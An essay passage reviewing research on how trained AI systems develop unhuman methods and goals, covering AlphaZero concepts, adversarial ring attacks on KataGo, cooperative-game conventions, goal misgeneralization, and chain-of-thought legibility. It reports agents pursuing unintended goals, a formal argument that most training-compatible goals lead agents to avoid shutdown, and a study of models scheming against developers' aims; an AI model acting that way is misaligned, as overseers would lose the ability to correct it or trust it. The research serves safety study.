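They first looked for signs that the network encoded concepts people lacked. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations spanned. The positions were about equally varied, spanning 728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human ones. At layer 19, deeper in the network, the activations spanned 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human ones. The number of directions is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, but the difference suggested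 where new ones might be found.

To find an individual concept, they started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In such a position AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that it appears in the network as a direction, a vector *v*. If $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activation after *t* moves of the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ the activation after *t* moves of a rejected one, they solve

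$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every } t$$

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. A vector of zeros would satisfy this as written, so in practice the concept has to be more present in the preferred line by some margin. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in *v* keeps the vector sparse, so that it represents little besides the concept. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The method is a convex optimisation, so any minimum it finds is the lowest possible.

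The researchers checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. The constraints held on 99% of unseen cases at layer 19 for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes, and 76% for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish. Shifting the network's activations towards a strategic theme also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, so the network uses these directions when it picks moves.

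Most candidate vectors were useless for teaching. Some stood for familiar ideas, and others applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried each concept on a student, an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program in the relevant positions. The student trained on example positions for the concept and was then tested on new ones. A comparison student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. A second filter kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than activations from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

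The four pupils were grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the number of puzzles.

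| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four grandmasters improved, one of them by only a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on other material, so some of the gain could have come from warming up or from easier puzzles in the last round. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty varied. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

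One puzzle shows what the players were learning. The grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The seemingly wasted move matters in one critical line, where White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The sacrifice works only because the pawn on h6 has left Black's king exposed. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster understood the bishop move and called it clever. On that concept, the same player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

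Provoking a pawn and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but combining them against the usual advice was new. Schut and colleagues often found familiar ideas combined in this way. They suggest that human players learn principles, such as controlling the centre and keeping the king safe, that limit which ideas they consider in a given position. AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches readily from one side of the board to the other. Much of this is unhuman method built from human concepts, which helps to explain why grandmasters could learn it from a few examples.

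The grandmasters did not learn everything they were shown. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up a pawn to gain space, then missed the corresponding idea in the final round. Understanding a move after seeing the calculations was also easier than finding one. A grandmaster described one of AlphaZero's solutions as a very nice idea that is hard to spot. The conclusion is also limited by the filters, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had been able to learn from examples. People can evidently learn some of an engine's unhuman methods if they are among the best players in the world and somebody has picked out the teachable concepts.

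### A ring of stones

Go offers a more practical case of a person learning an unhuman method, one that beats superhuman engines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go engine available to the public. During a game, these adversaries could only place stones or pass. In training, they could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but could not see the numbers inside it. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies.

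Wang and colleagues' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they trained another, which found a deeper weakness.

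In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. A human player would notice the danger and save the group, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the ring can't be saved, and the capture decides the game.

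| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing rule | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing rule | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits, without it | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

A visit is one step in which the search extends its tree of possible continuations. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The figures for the longest searches come from only 50 games each, but they leave little doubt that more calculation helps but does not remove the problem.

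The adversary beats KataGo, which beats human professionals, but is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, far too little to suggest that it had simply become the better player.

One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several more engines. KataGo had been widely used as a training partner since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before the adversary program found it.

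### Repairs that did not hold

The KataGo team responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the engine's training games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original adversary's win rate fell to almost zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired engine, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined this repair over a longer period and tried two others. By May 2024 KataGo had trained on many more such positions, including some from the newer attacks. A new adversary still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, playing against the December 2023 network, used a trick that did not involve rings. It set up a position in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not legally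 recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This worked in 91% of games at 512 visits.

Their second defence was to train KataGo against the latest adversary, then train the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. Each new version learned to beat the attacks it had trained against. At 65,536 visits, the final version still lost 42% of games to the final adversary. A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks harder.

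The third defence tested whether the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, as its developer had suggested. Such a network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might assess a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained an engine with a different design, a vision transformer, until it reached the level of top human players. It lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary adapted to it. They now suspect that the cause is self-play, because an engine that only faces opponents that play the way it does may never have to learn how rings affect a group's safety.

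The versions of the ring attack look much alike to a person and are all about equally easy to defend against, but the engines had to learn each one more or less separately. Tseng and colleagues found that protecting an engine against any one fixed attack took little compute, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover them all. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the engine keep adapting while it is under attack.

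### A forecast that failed

KataGo had the same objective in the games it lost as in those it won. An observer with Vingean uncertainty, who predicts the result without predicting the moves, would have bet heavily on KataGo against an opponent that amateurs could beat. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value network put its chance of winning above 99%, and it often changed that estimate only one move before the capture. Irpan wrote in 2016 that game programs have an exact measure of their own uncertainty and trust it blindly. KataGo did rely on its estimate blindly, but the estimate was not exact.

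The confident forecast rested on a record of games against strong opponents, who rarely steer towards rings. Suppose that KataGo wins 99.9% of games against ordinary players and 5% against those who know the attack, and that one opponent in a thousand knows it. Its overall rate of winning is then

$$0.999 \times 0.999 + 0.001 \times 0.05 \approx 0.998$$

A results table would not show the weakness, but the forecast would be wrong 19 times out of 20 for a match against someone who has studied the attack. An engine's average strength is poor evidence of how well it will play in the positions a particular opponent creates.

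KataGo lost because it misjudged positions, not because of its goal. It uses its estimates of winning to choose moves, and those estimates were high, so it was selecting the moves it rated best and rating them wrongly. The lost games alone would not have ruled out the goal of having its rings captured. KataGo's category of a safe group matches the human one in ordinary games but differs on rings, just as an image classifier's category of a dog can differ from ours on altered photographs. A few channels deep in its network respond very differently to a ring and to an almost identical shape with a gap. Training against the attack changed the same channels, which suggests that the error comes at least partly from how the network represents rings.

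### Where an engine's goal comes from

Engines show that a program can reach an ordinary goal by unhuman means, and that it can fail at that goal in unhuman ways. They offer almost no evidence about how a system comes to have one goal rather than another, because their goal comes from the rules and self-play corrects most departures from it. A habit that usually goes with winning, such as taking territory, lowers the engine's reward when it conflicts with winning, and self-play produces many games in which it does. KataGo's errors with ring-shaped groups show that self-play can miss some situations, but even there the search was choosing moves by their estimated chance of winning.

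AlphaGo's history illustrates how separate methods and goals are. It began by imitating human experts but later played move 37, so starting with human examples did not keep its methods human. Its goal came from the result of the game, not from those examples.

The lack of evidence about how goals form also weakens the case for optimism. Game engines reliably pursue victory, but that gives little reason to expect other systems to adopt the goals their developers intend, because most of those goals have no rules that determine, at the end of every episode, whether the system has achieved them.

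## Small agents: shared goals with strange conventions, familiar skills with wrong goals

A game engine can play in an unhuman way without doing worse, because its opponent does not need to understand its moves, but a partner in a cooperative game does. All the players in a cooperative game receive the same score, so researchers can hold the goal fixed and see how much an unhuman method hinders the people who have to work with it. Other researchers have built simple video games to study the opposite case, in which agents run, jump and dodge much as a person would but head for something that nobody intended.

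### Which lever to pull

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without speaking, and they score only if they pull the same one. When every lever pays 1 point, they can only guess, and they expect 0.1. Now suppose that one of the levers pays 0.9 instead. Two players who each pick at random among the nine better levers expect

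$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 1 \approx 0.11$$

while two players who both pull the odd lever get 0.9 every time. The odd lever pays the least, but it is the only one that two strangers can single out.

Self-play misses this because one agent controls both players during training. It can settle on the fourth lever and score 1 in every round. Another agent, trained separately, may settle on the seventh, and the two score nothing when they play together. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, self-play agents scored the full point in training but failed to coordinate with agents from other training runs. They had no reason to choose the 0.9 lever, because every other lever scored higher when the partner was a copy.

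If *J* is the expected score of a pair of policies, self-play looks for the pair with the highest $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Hu and colleagues' alternative, other-play, looks for the highest value of

$$E_{\phi}\left[\,J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\,\right]$$

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as shuffling the nine equal levers. A habit that depends on the labels now earns little. As *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) explains, the 0.9 lever has no counterpart to swap with, so an agent can choose it consistently.

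Always pulling the fourth lever is a convention, like driving on the left. More skill would not help an agent guess it, and following it is not a sign that an agent likes the fourth lever for its own sake.

Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, and use limited turns to give hints. The maximum score is 25.

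| Training method | Score with itself | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, plus practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, plus the same practice | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one of the failing pairs, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card.

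Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. This self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed of their training, so it shared conventions with those agents that were unfamiliar to people. The trial was small, and Hu and colleagues call its results preliminary, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on only 3.

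### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why self-play suits competition better than cooperation. An agent trained on copies of itself expects a partner or opponent who plays as well as it does. In their competitive example, the agent plans for a reward of 3 but gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it plans for 8 but gets 1 when its partner makes a mistake.

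They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both earn 20 points for each delivery. Some agents trained by self-play, and others trained with a small population of agents. A third group trained with a model of human play, which the researchers had built from recordings of people playing together, about 16 games in each of five kitchens.

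The self-play agents played very well with copies of themselves, but when they cooked with a simulated person, they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Sixty online participants then each played with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two kinds. They were clearly ahead in three kitchens and roughly even in two. Carroll and colleagues had excluded 41 games, many of them because the participants seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.06).

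Small habits caused the trouble. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and waited there while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents expected everyone to move in one direction for a given job and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. These habits don't matter to a partner who shares them. People learned to work around the agents, which probably explains why the gap was smaller than in the simulations.

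The human model may have helped only because it behaved more erratically than a copy of the agent would, so the agent learned to handle variety. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because training with a population did not fix the problem, but they could not rule it out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the idea some support. Its agent trained on a deliberately varied set of conventions, and in the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 participants scored higher with it than people typically do with an expert human partner.

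Players in a kitchen may share a score and still want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. The agent ignores this and adds onions, which ruins the soup. The player wanted something that the score did not measure, but the agent's behavior looks like another clumsy convention. A person in that kitchen could not easily tell whether the agent had misunderstood the plan or disregarded the preference behind it.

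These games also show a limit of Vingean uncertainty. If we know that a cook wants to serve soup, we can't predict the result as confidently as we can predict that a chess engine will win, because the result also depends on whether the cook's partner can follow the cook's steps.

### A price for departing from human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. Only one player can win outright, but hardly anyone gets far without help. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

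*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) describes an earlier program, DORA, that learned Diplomacy by self-play with no human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version, where self-play can in principle find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In the full game, it played well with copies of itself but poorly with other players. More computing power would not necessarily help, because a game with cooperation may have many workable conventions, and people use only a few.

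Their own program, Diplodocus, learned by self-play with a penalty. Each player *i* tries to maximise

$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda \, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, and $u_i$ is the score the player can expect. The policy $\tau_i$ is a human-like one, which the researchers got by training a network to imitate human games. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

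$$D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

which is zero if the two policies agree and grows as the player more often chooses actions that people rarely choose. The number λ sets the price of such a departure. With λ at zero only the score counts, and with a very large λ the player simply copies people.

If the values *Q*(*a*) of the actions are fixed, the best policy under this objective makes each action's probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, and B is worth 0.05 more on a scale where a complete victory is 1. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses B about 15% of the time, which is close to the human rate. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. The penalty therefore lets a player depart from human practice when there is enough to gain, and discourages it from doing so when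 there is nothing to gain.

Diplodocus's own play was only loosely tied to human play. To predict everyone's moves, it assumed a mixture of players with λ between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the first turn it chose its own orders with λ = 0.0001. It therefore predicted human-like play from the others and chose something close to the best reply.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four programs in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Seven equally skilled players would each average a score of about 14%.

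| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot, trained only to exploit a model of human play | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA, trained by self-play alone | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranks come from Elo ratings of the 43 players with at least five games. The two versions of Diplodocus differ in how strongly training tied some of the players to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people or even clearly beats BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much larger. DORA's conventions reduced a method that was superhuman with two players to one that was still roughly average with seven.

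Three expert players also judged the programs' games without knowing which was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

A variant of DORA that started from a network trained on human games still drifted away from human moves during self-play, much as AlphaGo had. Diplodocus's training penalized it for departing from a human-like policy that stayed fixed throughout. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained with a similar penalty, but its reference policy was updated as the model changed.

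### Moves a weaker player can follow

Chess commentators call moves that only a computer would make "engine moves". People who copy one often find that they cannot follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a test of whether a weaker player can make sense of a move. A move passes if the weaker player can take over afterwards and still do well. The test does not require an explanation in words, since some chess moves may have no short one.

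The experiments used two team versions of chess. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before every move decides whether the strong or the weak member plays it. In "hand and brain", the strong member names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak member chooses the move. The strong player on the opposing team was Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. The weak players were copies of Maia, a program that imitates human players, in this case those at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

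Hamade and colleagues built several partners for Maia, all of which beat Leela's team. The best scores were 66% of the points in the tag-team game, where a draw counts as half a win, and 60% in hand and brain. None of the partners was better than Leela at ordinary chess. The best one at hand and brain, Maia with a search added, won about 0.5% of the points against Leela in ordinary games.

The best tag-team partner gained its advantage despite playing weaker moves than Leela. On average, each of its own moves lost 0.21 percentage points more in winning chances than Leela's did, but its weak partner's moves lost 0.84 points less than those of Leela's weak partner. Part of this difference came from helping its partner, and part from luring the opposing Maia into mistakes. Strong human players do something similar. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain, he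 often picks worse moves that suit his partner better.

So an agent can give up some strength to use a method that others can follow, and with weak teammates the benefit can make up for the loss. However, the teammates in these experiments were programs, and Maia's games are only a stand-in for people's. In all of these games, information about the partner, or about what two strangers could both see, was enough to correct an unhuman method without changing the agents' goals.

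### Moving the coin

The coin-ignoring agent from Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralization has the opposite problem. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in situations unlike those it met in training but pursues a different goal from the intended one. The agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

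The developers had specified the reward correctly, but as in Turner's example of the red object, it fitted two goals equally well, because the agent touched the coin and reached the end at the same moment in every training level. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin somewhere else in the level, the two goals called for different actions. The agent generally ran past the coin to the end, dodging enemies as skilfully as before.

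This is not reward hacking, because the CoinRun agent scores badly by the very reward that trained it.

Running right is probably easier to learn than finding the coin, because the agent does not have to recognise the coin. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In those levels, running right no longer reliably led to the coin, so an agent that ignored it earned fewer points.

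To classify such a failure, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal or like a fixed routine. Let τ now stand for a path through the game. They average the probability of the path over many possible goals and over many possible routines, and call the results $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization means a low reward together with

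$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a small grid world, this test put the probability of goal pursuit above 99.9% for an agent that reliably went to the wrong square, and at about 7% for one that wandered after its starting point changed. The test has to assume how an agent with a given goal behaves, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent's goal still applies. Langosco and colleagues add that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

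Further tests complicated the simple description of what the agent had learned. The agent consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then changed the wall so that the agent could pass through it. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor went straight through and kept going right, away from the positions the critic valued most. Anyone who had inferred from the critic's estimates that the agent's goal was to reach the wall would have predicted the wrong action.

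### Collecting keys for their own sake

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns reward for opening chests in a maze, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, and an agent that gathered keys and opened chests along the way did well. When the researchers reversed the proportions, half the keys were useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest.

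This is a small example of a means becoming an end, at least as far as behaviour can show. Keys were a more plentiful source of progress than rewards, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that this made it easier for the agent to learn to pursue keys. Sometimes the agent also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach keys it had already collected, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. A human player might gather too many keys, but chasing pictures of keys one already has is stranger. The agent seems to have done this because its category of a key included the pictures.

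### Following the wrong guide

Researchers designed these games to separate one goal from another, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a case that arose in an agent built for other purposes. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had a guide, a program that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the guide and remember the route.

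At test time the researchers replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, navigating obstacles and collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could have noticed the mistake, because its inputs included the rewards it had just received. But in training, following the guide had meant visiting the spheres in the correct order, and at test time the agent kept following the guide when the order was wrong.

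When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill, got stuck near the top of the map and collected few penalties. Goal misgeneralization can do more damage than ordinary incompetence because the agent keeps its skill and uses it to pursue the wrong goal, as the agent that followed the bad guide did.

Shah and colleagues count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well. Their definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally or desire it, so the experiments show that training can leave a system reliably doing the wrong task, but not that small agents want things.

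### Which of the possible goals training picks

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions under which the agent's actions in training were optimal. For CoinRun, this set includes reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. It also includes any number of bizarre goals, such as reaching the coin when it is where it was in training and hiding in a corner in all other cases.

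From this set Krakovna and Kramar derive a worrying result. Suppose that an agent finds itself in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and that it could reach *n* different states and keep returning to them. For any goal that favours shutting down, one can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those *n* states. The new goal fits the training just as well, and it favours carrying on. At least a fraction

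$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of the compatible goals therefore leads the agent to avoid shutdown, or nine in ten if *n* is 9. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has learned a goal, that it cares a good deal about the distant future, and that training picks a goal from the set at random.

The experiments with small agents give some reason to doubt the last of these assumptions. Bizarre goals vastly outnumber simple ones, so a goal picked at random would almost always be bizarre. Yet when Langosco and colleagues repeated their training runs with different random seeds, the agents behaved consistently and in ways that were easy to describe, such as going right, going to the top corner or collecting the keys. They also trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, and this preference for colour over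 shape is no stranger than the opposite preference.

Training seems to favour goals that are easy to learn, and in these small games such goals were also easy for people to name. But a CoinRun level contains little more than a coin, a wall, some obstacles and a direction of travel, so an agent has few ways to form a stranger goal. The researchers also tested mainly for goals they had thought of, so they would have missed more complicated goals that matched "go right" in every test.

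### Later work and larger models

If developers know which goals their training fails to distinguish, they can add situations that separate them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returns to the keys and chests and divides the levels accordingly. An agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that wants only chests when a level has 3 keys and 10 chests, but it makes long detours when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. Its regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it actually gets, is much higher in the second kind of level. Training that looks for high-regret situations should therefore lead developers towards the levels that separate the two goals, without anyone having to guess the wrong goal first.

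New experience might also help without rewards. In *CoinRun* (2023), developers let their agent keep learning in levels where the coin had moved, but gave it no information about reward there, and they report that it went for the coin. Langosco and colleagues' agent had met no such levels before its test. Either way, developers still have to find the right situations. Shah and colleagues point out that training always contains features that nobody thinks to vary, such as the absence of a pandemic, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them.

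Writers on AI risk often use these small agents as examples. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the coin agent to explain how a powerful system could learn a wrong goal from a perfectly specified reward. The example is evidence that this can happen, but not of how often it will. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of the cases in their own collection to produce the failure, so these cases give little information about its frequency.

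Large models can have this problem too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it responded, "What's 6?" The examples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "ask something first", and the model followed the second.

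But Gopher had learned from human text what a number is and what such a question is for, whereas the CoinRun agent started with only pixels and a reward. Such prior knowledge could make the intended goal the easiest one to learn. It could also let a system work out what its developers want and act accordingly during training for reasons of its own. The CoinRun agent lacked this knowledge, so its behaviour doesn't show which outcome is more likely in a large model.

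## Language models: what reinforcement learning does to the way they reason

Unlike AlphaZero and the CoinRun agent, a language model already writes like a human when reinforcement learning begins. A reasoning model uses this ability to produce a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the answer, so it doesn't require the chain of thought to stay readable.

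In that text, a model may start to mix several human languages, abbreviate its notes, use ordinary words in new senses, or repeat phrases that add nothing to the reasoning. These changes can look like the beginnings of a machine language, and each can make a chain of thought less legible, meaning harder for a person or a weaker model to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests legibility with a weaker model, because developers increasingly have models monitor one another and train small models on the reasoning of large ones.

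### Mixed languages

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards without human examples, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. During training, its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model's training text, which was in several languages, especially English and Chinese. Bilingual people also switch languages while they work, and a reader who knows both can usually follow them.

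DeepSeek took two steps to make the next model, R1, easier to read. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, some of these came from R1-Zero itself, after people had filtered and corrected them. DeepSeek then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

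$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

The reward for consistent language can have more influence than its size suggests, because the algorithm scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. Suppose that all 16 attempts at an easy question are correct. Correctness alone would give each a score of zero, since none is better than the average. But if eight attempts are entirely in English and eight are 90% English, their total rewards are 2.0 and 1.9. The mean is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the scores are +1 and −1. Correctness alone would produce the same scores on a question that the model gets right half the time. On questions the model has already mastered, consistency of language is therefore the main thing training can still improve.

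DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that the language reward slightly reduced performance in a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, and coding scores fell a little. This is only weak evidence that the mixed-language text held thoughts that English could not express, because any second reward can compete with the first, and a small model may not respond as a large one would.

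Rewarding a model for results can also push it towards reasoning in a single language. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes multilingual models whose reasoning reverted during training to the language that had dominated their pretraining, while their performance in languages with little training text fell sharply. Speakers of those languages would find the reasoning harder to read, though it would be no less human.

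More recently, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card. Apollo reports that the foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, and that they were more common when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops. These figures probably understate how much the models mix languages, because they would not count French or Spanish words, which use the Latin script.

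### Shorthand that people also use

Developers often penalise long chains of thought because they cost money to produce. A model trained this way might compress its written reasoning into a code of its own. DeepSeek's later model V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty, seems to do something like this. When it works through a logic puzzle, it drops verbs and spaces, and it may shorten "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".

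But these abbreviations save hardly any tokens. "Dog" is one token for the model, and "Dg" is two. A critic of the idea that models are inventing languages wrote out a 92-token passage of V3.2's shorthand in full, and it came to 89 tokens. A code that had evolved to save tokens would not use more of them than the English it replaced. The model seems instead to be imitating how people abbreviate when they are in a hurry.

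Language models also imitate people's typing errors. Some chains of thought contain a Chinese character that makes no sense in context but sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake because they type Chinese by spelling out its sounds. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the error from people's text.

Shorthand with human origins can still be hard to read, since many people cannot read a colleague's notes, or their own after a month. But a reader who knows how people abbreviate can work out what "Dg" means, especially if the model has just defined it. The method behind the notes may be entirely familiar.

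### The vocabulary of o3

Some of the strangest published chains of thought come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They include strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Every word is English, so a language-consistency reward like DeepSeek's would give this string the maximum score.

Schoen and colleagues examined this vocabulary in 2025, in a study of scheming that OpenAI ran with Apollo. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The researchers compared how often words appeared in o3's reasoning and in ordinary web text. People who have since argued over the results say that "overshadow" appeared at up to 60,000 times its web rate on difficult science questions. That is too high to be explained by a few transcripts picked for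 their oddity. But such a ratio can make a word seem more common in the reasoning than it is, because the word may be very rare on the web. At that rate, a word that makes up one ten-millionth of web text would account for only 6 in every 1,000 words of o3's reasoning.

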